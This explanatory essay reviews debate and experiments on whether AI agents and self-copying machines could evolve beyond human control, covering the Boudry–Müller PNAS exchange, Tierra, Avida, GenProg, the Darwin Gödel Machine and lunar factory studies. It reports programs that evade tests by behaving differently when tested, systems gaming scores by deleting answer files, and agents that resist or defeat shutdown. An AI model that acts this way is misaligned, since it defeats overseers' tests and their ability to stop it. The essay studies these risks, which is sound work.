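Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the market's rules, and nothing in the results resembles power-seeking. The experiment does show that selection for cheapness also lowered accuracy. A breeder would soon notice arithmetic errors and penalize them, but a side effect that rarely shows up in tests would be much harder to breed out.

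An AI that understood how people choose between AIs could also hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection doesn't explain how it became so. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks, but training might produce the aims, as it did for the AI that collected useless keys. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as non-Darwinian, but grant that the distinction would be little comfort in a catastrophe.

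They do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Over many generations, this could produce agents that seek dominance and resist shutdown. Even then, they think an intelligent AI might plan its successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Lo and Zhao's model shows how such planning could fail. If agents judge variants of themselves by a mistaken standard, more searching takes them to the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection can eventually correct the error, perhaps slowly, but it favours growth, which the owner may not have wanted either.

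### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry responded to Müller's group in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and then condensed it into a letter to PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and they disagree mainly about how close it is.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as breeding. Anyone can modify an open-weight model and pass it on, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller's group wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares the process to the breeding of medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people shaped without a central plan. On this view, many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. The two sides also disagree about the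 Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller's group sees it as moving towards an ecosystem, but humans chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so Boudry's description fits better. Neither description fits the factory well, because an agent there decides which other agents to start.

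Boudry doubts that greater intelligence makes an AI harder to control, since chess computers have improved for decades without becoming less obedient. The reply is that people will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in a million actions. A test of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of missing it, but a million copies that each take a thousand actions a day would do it about a thousand times a day. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that testers will probably see only outward behaviour, but says that breeders always worked this way. Dog breeders did, but they never had to release a million identical dogs at once.

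They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AIs could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation, making an ecosystem possible. Boudry argues that real deception requires a deceiver with a stake in the result. The genes behind a moth's markings spread when the markings fool birds, but in Boudry's view a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry also says that these systems act only when asked. That describes a chatbot better than the factory's agents, which work from standing instructions for months. And if an agent's text persuades someone to leave it running, it stays running whether or not the deception was "real" in Boudry's sense.

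Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which language models copied themselves as evidence that the threat is near. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but think the ability could lead to an ecosystem. Their original paper had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. They replied that Boudry had misread the comparison, which they said was about routes to a disaster that people know in advance and could restrict. Boudry then doubted that anyone had known all the routes to COVID-19, because many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. If Boudry is right, that is also a reason to expect surprises from AI, as Boudry accepts.

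The most general argument in the reply is an appeal to precaution. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution tends to ignore the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, kept fossil fuels burning, and their pollution killed tens of thousands of people. Boudry is more open to a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes. Even the Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures, so somebody still has to estimate what a measure costs and how much risk it removes. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

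### Humans and AI as one unit

Both sides treat people and AIs as separate populations. Rainey has proposed that they could instead become a single evolving unit. Something similar happened when two ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell, and the descendants of one of them, the mitochondria, can no longer live on their own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight transitions of comparable importance in nearly four billion years.

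For a person and an AI to form such a unit, the AI would have to be passed from parent to child along with the genes. Parents might, for example, copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. Selection could then act on the pair, and an AI that harmed its person would be less likely to have descendants. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) extends the theory from components acquired from outside, as in the early cell, to components that a lineage produces itself, as humans produce AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists feedback loops and growing human dependence on AI as early signs.

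Dependence on AI isn't enough, because the AI's reproduction must also be tied to the person's. The factory agents don't meet this condition. If they copied themselves every five days, they would go through about 2,000 generations in one human generation of about 30 years. Competition among the agents would shape them long before any selection on human-AI pairs could.

### What a copy inherits

To evolve, whether on their own or with people, AIs must pass traits to their copies. An AI agent has at least four ways to do this.

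| What passes to the copy | What it determines | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | general abilities and habits | further training, or merging two models |
| Code | how the model acts and which tools it has | a programmer or an agent edits it |
| Instructions | role, goals and limits | a person or the parent agent rewrites them |
| Memory files | what the agent knows about its work | the agent adds notes as it goes |

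Many agents are little more than a rented model and a folder of text files that describe their role, rules and past work. Anyone who copies the folder and connects it to the same model has copied the agent in most of the ways that matter to its owner. Such agents can have separate lineages even though they all run on the same weights. The company that rents out the model can cut them all off, unless they switch to an open-weight model on their own computers.

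In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore recommend examining the whole agent and its surroundings, not just the model. They point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory during a single continuous run. Such an agent can acquire heritable differences before anyone retrains the model.

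Heredity also has to be accurate enough. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate in the 1970s. Suppose a variant makes *s* copies in the time that a competitor makes one, and a fraction *Q* of its copies are exact. It then produces *sQ* exact copies for each copy of the competitor. If the variant can't reappear by chance, it persists only if *sQ* is greater than 1, or

*Q* > 1/*s*.

A variant that copies twice as fast as its competitors persists only if more than half its copies are exact. This becomes difficult for long messages. If each symbol has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a message of about 700 symbols comes out intact only half the time, so a twofold advantage can't preserve anything longer. Living cells can preserve much longer messages because they proofread their DNA. Boudry and Friederich cite a typical rate of at most one mutation per ten billion base pairs.

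Computers can copy even more accurately, since a program can check each copy of the weights against the original and recopy them if the two differ. *Q*, the probability of an error-free copy, is then practically 1, far above Eigen's threshold. But this checking also removes random mutation, so any variation has to come from retraining, editing or notes.

The threshold also applies to notes and instructions. Suppose the foundry agent finds a trick that lets an agent leave 10% more successors. The trick lasts only if more than 91% of new agents receive it intact. If parents write a fresh summary for each successor and leave the trick out of one summary in five, it disappears unless later agents rediscover it. Poor note-taking therefore limits evolution as well as competence. But a trait can survive rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents evolved even though the model reworded every inherited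 prompt quite freely.

### How long selection takes

Even with perfect heredity, a small advantage spreads slowly. Suppose a population of AI copies doubles every five days, so that one copy becomes about a billion after 30 doublings, or 150 days. If one copy in a million has a change that makes it grow 10% faster, it doubles 11 times while the others double 10 times, so the ratio of the variant to the others doubles every 50 days. The variant needs about 20 of these 50-day doublings, or roughly 1,000 days, to reach half the population. After the first 150 days, it would make up only eight in a million. A variant that grows twice as fast as the others gains a doubling on them every five days and reaches half the population in about 100 days.

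No population could keep doubling every five days for 1,000 days, because 200 doublings would produce about 10⁶⁰ copies, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The copies would run out of computers within months. Until then, most would resemble the first copy, unless a variant with a very large advantage appeared.

Small advantages therefore matter mainly after growth has stopped. If copies keep replacing one another at the old pace on a fixed number of machines, the 10% variant continues to spread and still takes about 1,000 days in all. If they replace one another a tenth as often, it takes 10,000 days, or 27 years. If every copy keeps its machine, the variant stops spreading.

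These times apply only if a trait passes solely from a copy to its descendants. If the foundry agent writes its trick in a file that every agent reads, the whole population might adopt it within a day. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection is much weaker when traits spread between agents this way, because an agent's success depends less on its ancestry. That may not reassure the owner, since a shared file could spread a way of avoiding shutdown just as quickly.

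## What evolving programs have done in computer experiments

Calculating how fast a trait will spread once it exists is fairly easy, but predicting which traits will appear is much harder. Since about 1990, researchers have studied the second problem by running self-copying programs and observing which traits evolve.

### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, built by the ecologist Thomas Ray at the University of Delaware. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. The ancestor did nothing but measure its own length, reserve a block of memory of that size, copy itself into the block one instruction at a time and set the copy running. The world had room for 60,000 instructions. Once about 375 programs had filled 80% of it, a routine that Ray named the reaper began deleting them,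 roughly oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper there would be no room for anything new to be born.

Ray also designed Tierra to make copying errors. It flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies differed from its parent. Nobody chose which programs reproduced, so Tierra is an ecosystem scenario, although Ray wrote its rules.

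The ancestor found its own parts by searching for short patterns of instructions called markers. The marker for the start of the copying routine and the marker for the end of the program differed by a single bit. If an error flipped that bit, the program stopped measuring itself too early and got a length of 45 instructions instead of 80. Its child then had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other's memory but let them run each other's code, so the child found a copying routine in a neighbouring program and used it to reproduce.

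The ancestor has 400 bits, so an error in that particular bit should occur about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births, or every 4 to 10 million instructions executed. In Ray's runs, parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they were small and quick to copy, so they took up memory that hosts needed. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not reach a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered.

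An arms race followed, in which programs of 79 instructions appeared that the parasites could not exploit, and then a parasite of 51 instructions that could exploit them. Other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a program's copying code, it copied that program instead of itself. These programs drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back. Finally, a program of 27 instructions appeared that sat between two of these cooperators and intercepted control as it passed between them. All this took about a billion executed instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used.

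In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that programs became efficient fastest when mutation affected one in four of them per generation. The smallest replicator had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. When mutation affected half the programs or more, the population often died out, much as Eigen's error threshold would suggest.

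### Defences that slow everything down

Parasites can also make their hosts more complicated. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) studied strings of instructions that copy whichever string binds to them. A parasite is a string that others copy but that copies nothing itself. It needs no copying code, so it can be very short, and short strings take less time to copy. In earlier experiments, any string could meet any other, and parasites soon wiped out the whole population. On a grid where strings met only their neighbours, 12 of 20 runs still ended in extinction, while the other eight lasted the full two million time steps.

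In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, the replicators evolved to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying a partner. This seemingly useless step slowed every copy, including copies of parasites, which reduced the parasites' relative speed advantage. Suppose a replicator takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite takes 20, so parasites multiply three times as fast. If every copy takes 60 extra steps, the times become 120 and 80, and parasites multiply only 1.5 times as fast.

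The replicators then evolved a sort of password check. A replicator handed control to its partner and went on copying only if the partner had the code to hand it back. Short parasites failed this check, but new ones that passed it soon appeared, and the replicators accumulated more checks. At one point only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With so few parasites, elaborate defences wasted time, so simpler replicators spread and parasites returned.

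Most of the new parasites descended from mutated replicators rather than from older parasites, so deleting every parasite would have eliminated them only temporarily. If the same were true of the factory, the owner could remove every agent that lives off the others, and new ones would still evolve from the agents that had behaved well.

### Ofria's test

Avida, a later system, gives its programs extra processor time for doing small computing tasks, so a program that does more of them copies itself faster. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations. Faster copying would have made the results harder to interpret, so he tried to remove every mutation that caused it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the case in a collection of first-hand stories from researchers.

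Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, as intended, and then rose. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that mutants had spread by not copying themselves when they received those inputs. The system therefore didn't delete them, even though they copied themselves faster than their ancestors outside the test.

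Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as in the main world. This helped, but speeds still rose, because some programs now did the profitable tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed went on to copy faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting, as it ran, any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

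Ofria wanted to select against fast copying, but his test selected only against programs that copied fast while being tested. The survivors included programs that were no faster anywhere and programs that were faster only outside the test, and the second kind had more descendants. Müller's group predicted that imperfect attempts to stop AIs from reproducing would favour the best evaders, and this experiment is a small example. It also bears on Boudry's argument that real deception requires a deceiver with a stake in the result, because these programs defeated two versions of the test with no more of a stake than a moth has in its markings.

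Selecting programs by their test scores can fail in a similar way. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, gives more offspring to versions that pass more tests. When researchers tried it on a broken sorting program, it evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order. In another experiment, one version deleted the files that held the correct answers, and then it and the competing versions all got perfect scores. People eventually noticed and closed the loopholes in the GenProg cases. These examples come from a "greatest hits" collection of 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues picked from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

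### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a replicator that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited time, then separated them. A string could overwrite itself or its partner. The language had instructions for copying a single byte but none for copying a whole program, and the experiment used no score to reward programs.

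Self-copying programs arose and took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Most of them came from strings rewriting themselves and one another, and they appeared even with random mutation switched off. None appeared in another simple language, SUBLEQ, perhaps because its shortest known replicator is much longer. So programs can start copying themselves even in a language without a "copy yourself" command, but leaving that command out may help if replication needs a long program.

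In a follow-up, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026), random programs also had mathematical problems to solve. The system never copied programs itself, but it let those that solved their problem interact more often. Over a million rounds, self-copying and problem-solving evolved together. This falls between a breeder and an ecosystem scenario, because the programs did the copying while the researchers' rule gave some of them more opportunities to interact. Skill at mathematics helped only programs that could already copy themselves, and the others were eventually overwritten.

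Cooperation can also evolve in such worlds. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes programs that use limited energy to compute, interact and reproduce. They converged on strategies that did not destroy their partners, even when cooperating took several steps of computation and they had to get their energy from joint tasks. That is encouraging, though joint tasks themselves reward a program for keeping its partners intact. The factory's agents would have a similar incentive only while they needed each other's copper and castings.

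### Variants written by language models

A random bit flip usually breaks a program, whereas a language model can write changes that are likely to work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which both sides of the PNAS exchange cited, began with one simple coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. At each of 80 steps, a rule picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent examined logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and edited its own code to produce a new agent. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

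The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%, so the improvement carried over to another model. The best agent's line of descent included two dips in score. A version of the system that kept no archive and always built on its latest agent did worse.

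Zhang and colleagues wrote the rule that chose parents, and the agents could not change it, so this was breeding, as Boudry held. They ran everything in isolated environments and found no sign of malicious behaviour. But in a side experiment on reducing how often a model makes things up (hallucination), one agent scored well without solving the problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit how they modify themselves. This gives agents more control over the variants they produce, which is different from deciding which variants get copied.

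In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write small programs that run in a shared memory and win by making the others crash. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and rewrite such programs. Without evolution, the model's programs each beat only 1.7% of human-written programs on average. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the specialists beat or tied 96.3% of these programs, but a typical specialist alone beat or tied only 27.9%.

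In a second experiment, each new fighter had to beat all the previous champions. The fighters became better against human-written programs they had never faced. Across 96 separate runs, they also came to behave slightly more alike, though this showed up only in the statistics and their code stayed as varied as before. The best fighters tended to run many threads at once, since an opponent has to halt every thread to kill the program. Kumar and colleagues had defined fitness by survival, so this was also a breeder scenario, and it produced roughly what they had selected for. An owner who keeps whichever agents are interrupted least might unintentionally get agents that are similarly hard to stop.

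Such selection can eliminate all but one lineage. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, all 20 agents at the end of a run descended from a single founder in 8 of the 10 runs where agents paid for every token. This never happened when the researchers removed agents at random, but an average of only 6.7 founding lineages survived in those runs. The loss of most lineages in a population of 20 is therefore weak evidence of selection without a comparison to random removal.

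### Agents that make their own copies

In Pilgrim's market an outside program did the copying, but Hintze built language models that produced their own offspring. Each model wrote a text that served as both the program for training its successor and the training data. The surrounding software ran the text but never inspected it or determined what the offspring would be. Most of these models were tiny, with at most about 1.2 million weights.

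Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all of them fatal. When Hintze added a long passage of comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless change survived and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. Selection could improve the models, but it also favoured more accurate copying, and a language model, unlike an animal, can reduce its error rate to zero. For a real model with 0.6 billion weights, teaching a successor took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the successor acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce this way for now.

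Agents that can reproduce may do so even if nobody tells them to. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world where agents gathered energy and could reproduce once they had 150 units. They reproduced without being instructed to, mostly soon after reaching that minimum. The paper suggests an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but that seems a lot to infer from agents using an available option, especially since language models learn from so much text about living things and survival games.

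### From small programs to AI agents

Exploitation of tests applies most directly to AI agents, because it requires only that variants differ and that the test measures only part of what they do. If the factory's owner approves new agents by trying them in a simulated foundry, this favours agents that behave well in simulated foundries, whether or not they behave well in real ones. Ofria's final remedy applies less well, because Ofria could see every program, measure the one trait that mattered and delete offenders at once. An owner whose agents rent computers from a dozen companies may be unable to do any of these things.

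Parasitism can arise among AI agents wherever one agent can reproduce using another's resources. For example, a foundry agent that starts its sub-agents on the copper works' account can afford more of them than one that uses its own budget. Tierra's parasites relied on a permission that Ray had left open, and an owner can close such permissions by giving each site separate accounts and passwords. The replicators evolved password-like checks, but these worked only until parasites appeared that could pass them, so the owner should expect to update the defences too.

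The conditions in these experiments are a poor match for those AI agents face. Every Tierra program got a free processor and had nothing to do except copy itself. An AI agent needs a computer that somebody pays for, and it usually has to do useful work to keep it. Ray also imposed the mutation rate, and evolution may stall without that pressure. Lehman and colleagues mention experiments in which programs could evolve their own mutation rate, and it fell to zero. If 300 factory agents each started one successor a month, they would need about 17 months to reach 5,000 births, which Tierra reached in about four million instructions. But births may be the wrong thing to count, because a language model can rewrite its successor's instructions without waiting for a random bit flip to improve them. Masumori (2026) points out in *OpenLife* that researchers have studied lifelike programs mostly in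 simple, closed worlds with fixed rules, and that whether such programs could sustain themselves in the real world is largely untested.

In one respect, though, AI agents look easier to evolve than the programs of 1991. Ray thought that computer viruses could replicate but were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to machine code breaks it. So he invented a language for Tierra that tolerated such changes better, and ran it only on a simulated computer, partly out of concern that evolving viruses could be hard to eradicate. AI agents can be instructed in plain English, which already tolerates changes in wording. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment produced 1,751 reworded prompts, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round.

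## Machines that build machines: design studies and robot experiments

Unlike Tierra's programs, the factory AI's agents need furnaces and power stations as well as computers, and the AI has so far bought all of these from people. This gives the owner some control, because an agent without money can't buy a furnace. Machines that could build everything they needed would not depend on money. John von Neumann showed that such machines are logically possible. Engineers' design studies since then suggest that a machine could make most of itself, but machines in laboratory experiments have made very little of themselves.

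### Von Neumann's constructor

People used to argue that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. An assembly line makes cars, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. There also seemed to be a logical obstacle. To copy itself, a machine needs a complete description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's design avoids this with four parts:

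- a builder, which makes whatever machine a description specifies;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the builder and then the copier, gives the new description to the new machine and starts it;
- a description of the builder, copier and controller.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as a pattern to copy. It doesn't need a description of the description because it can copy the pattern without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can copy a page in any language.

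*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) recounts von Neumann's informal version of a self-copying machine, which sits in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether its instruction tape calls for that part, and throws it back if not. Once it has assembled a second machine, it copies its own tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches it on. Von Neumann later proved that self-copying is possible in a more abstract world, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states.

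The design also allows heredity. Suppose the description includes a drill, and an error changes the drill's length from 10 to 12 centimetres. The builder makes a longer drill and the copier duplicates the altered description, so all later machines in that line have the longer drill. If a machine's arm gets bent, its offspring still have straight arms, because the builder works from the description, not the parent's body. An error in the description of the copier would probably end the line. If the longer drill helps a machine copy itself faster, all of Lewontin's conditions hold. But von Neumann did little work on whether such machines would improve over the generations.

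He did see that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. If a robot is complete except for one fuse, another robot can "reproduce" by putting the fuse in. So a claim that a machine has copied itself means little until we know what parts it was given.

### A factory on the Moon

Freitas and Gilbreath's book reports on a 1980 NASA summer study in which one team designed a factory that would use only lunar soil and sunlight. It starts as a 100-tonne "seed". Mining robots dig up soil, and paving robots use focused sunlight to melt some of it into a floor. A chemical plant extracts useful elements, other machines turn these into parts, and robots assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.

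In this design, the factory as a whole replicates, but no single machine in it can copy itself, so a paving robot that escaped would have no descendants. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, contrasts such a factory with a machine that duplicates itself completely, as a bacterium does.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that the team assumed a seed could make 100 tonnes of its own components per year. This was a trial value, which rough estimates of the equipment's mass and power seemed to support. If each factory builds its replicas alone and the first year goes on setting up, there are 512 factories after ten years. Growth is faster if all the existing factories work together on each new one, so that it can start helping sooner. Building up *N* factories' worth of extra capacity then takes

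1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years,

which comes to ten years for about 12,000 factories. Their output would be about a million tonnes a year. After 18 years it would be around 4 billion tonnes, roughly the industrial output of the whole world at the time. These figures assume that nothing runs short.

### Closure and the last few percent

A self-building machine system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. Freitas and Zachary also count information, meaning whether the system can direct the work without outside help.

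Full closure is hard to reach because each new machine has parts of its own. Suppose the seed contains 1,000 kinds of part that it can't yet make, and the machines for making them contain 500 further kinds, which require machines with 250 more. If the number keeps halving, the total is 2,000 kinds. If each round adds 90% as many new kinds as the last, the total is 10,000, and if it adds 100% or more, the list never ends. Real machines share many parts, so the list probably does end, but Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

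The same problem applies to materials. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a lunar factory made from only 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. With the 84 elements that American industry used, it would need almost 3,000 kilograms. In either case, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for the first 90%. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was achievable, with the rest coming from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

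Microchips are usually the first thing engineers choose to import. Making a few ounces of chips takes many tonnes of equipment, as the engineer George Friedman observed in a remark quoted by Freitas and Merkle. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine of several tonnes that finished one chip a minute would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips. Putting a chip plant in the seed would therefore replace a small import with a lot of precision machinery that the seed would also have to make.

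Even a small import can give its supplier considerable power. Suppose a factory can make 96 of its 100 tonnes and has to import the other 4. To grow from one factory to 1,000, it needs

999 × 4 = 3,996 tonnes

of imports, about half of them during the last doubling. If the supplier stops after 400 tonnes, growth stops at 101 factories, however much ore and sunlight is left.

The 101 factories still keep running, at least until their imported parts wear out. They may also have a stockpile, since a few tonnes of chips would fit in a lorry. A factory on Earth can also try another seller. If ten companies make the parts, all ten would have to refuse to sell to stop the growth. A shortage could also favour designs that need fewer imports. A factory that needs only 2 tonnes of imports can make twice as many copies from the same shipment as one that needs 4.

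Later lunar plans start smaller and rely on people for longer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* proposes a starter kit of 5 to 10 tonnes, with two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. Operators on Earth would use it to build the full factory by remote control. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years. The first machines would not be able to reproduce themselves fully, and operators would hand over control as the machines became able to make more of their own parts. Nobody has built any of these factories.

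### Could NASA have switched it off?

The 1980 team also warned that if one machine began to concentrate on copying itself and neglected its other work, its descendants might soon outnumber the rest. Machines that repaired their own kind and dismantled others would spread too, even if nobody had programmed them to favour related machines. Faking the signs of kinship would then be an advantage, because a machine that others repaired would have more resources left for building copies. Freitas and Gilbreath thought such evolutionary arguments might apply better to machines than to people, since a machine's behaviour really is in a program that it can pass on. The team borrowed these arguments from biology, much as Hendrycks did four decades later, and had no machines on which to test them.

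The team was fairly relaxed about controlling the population of large factories. The instructions could include a counter that ended copying after a set number of generations, and a signal from Earth could cut the main power line. An animal would be harder to shut down this way because each of its cells produces its own energy. Small machines of 100 to 10,000 kilograms worried the team more, because a large population of them might become almost physically impossible to control. One suggestion was to build predator machines to take them apart.

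The team was less confident about the off switch, because a system that can repair itself in an unfamiliar place may also be able to rewire or reprogram itself. The team concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to defeat its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and altering its own hardware or instruments. It did not establish whether these would be enough. Coding agents built by Zhang and colleagues have since shown some of these abilities by inspecting and rewriting their own code, though they ran on computers that people could unplug.

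Even a working switch may be hard to use if people depend on what it turns off. The report raises the question of whether Americans in 1980 could have "unplugged" all their computers, or the Social Security Administration. The pump factory's owner would have the same difficulty shutting off the city's water supply.

### Robots that assemble, grow and evolve

Robots have copied themselves, but only from complex, ready-made parts. In 2005 a robot made of joinable motorised cubes, called Molecubes, built a replica of itself from more cubes. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, class this as reproduction without evolution because the copy was identical and had no equivalent of genes. The experiment resembles von Neumann's example of a robot missing only a fuse, though it required more assembly.

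In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that grow by absorbing parts. Each module is a 280-gram bar that has a magnet at each end and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and then folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope. In other tests, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it, and one robot helped a flat arrangement of bars fold into a tetrahedron.

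Every bar came with a motor and a charged battery. A person controlled the robots from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement, and the researchers had arranged a ledge and an obstacle to help with the folding. The experiment shows that robots can use and replace standard parts, but it is little evidence that they could make them. A population of such robots could still grow by scavenging parts from other robots, for as long as people kept making those robots.

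Evolution in hardware has been slow. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes Tadro, a swimming robot that researchers used to study how fish evolved backbones. In each generation, three robots competed to reach a light. The researchers bred from the best ones for ten generations, making each new tail by hand from gelatine. The experiment involved about 30 robots, compared with thousands of programs in a single Tierra run.

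More automated systems have followed. Eiben and colleagues describe a 2015 system that built and tested evolving robots one at a time with some human help, and a 2019 project that assembled them automatically. As of 2021, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. The usual solution is to print the body and have robot arms add the other components from a stock of parts. Because this happens in one facility, people can count the offspring or stop production, and Eiben and colleagues would keep production in one facility.

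One robot study tested the NASA team's idea about kinship. Winfield recounts how Waibel, Floreano and Keller evolved the behaviour of small robots that pushed tokens to a nest. One robot could move a small token, but a large token took several robots. When both were available, unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, which gave each robot the highest individual score. Related robots evolved to push large ones together, even though each gave up some of its own score. This supports the view that close copies may cooperate. However, the robots did not build their own successors, and the researchers decided what counted as success.

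### How fast could a robot economy double?

Human industry already has closure, since the factories in a large economy can together make more factories, but it needs workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots could do all the work in physical production. The calculation uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each holds. Von Neumann also devised a method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand when it reinvests its output. For the American tables, this method gives a doubling of output roughly every year.

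This is much faster than today's growth because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without more people to staff them. If factories can make their own workers, this limit disappears. The estimate changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Binder's estimate |
|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, with output going into growth | doubles about every year |
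| the same, with construction delays | doubles in well under two years |
| half of output goes to growth | doubles every 20 months |
| no fossil fuels | doubles in closer to two years than one |
| robots and chips cost ten times as much | little change |
| growth starts from today's economy | several years for the first doubling |

The most important assumption is that AI can do the cognitive work of humans at a competitive price and can operate robots. Binder doesn't predict when this will happen. If humans still had to do one task in 20, Binder thinks production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, because workers freed from the other tasks could do that one. This seems optimistic if the remaining task takes years to learn, as repairing chip-making equipment does.

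The estimate is also for an entire economy, including its mines and chip plants, so it doesn't show that the factory AI could double its own holdings in a year without trading with anyone. An AI that controlled 1% of such an economy would probably depend on the other 99% for most of its parts.

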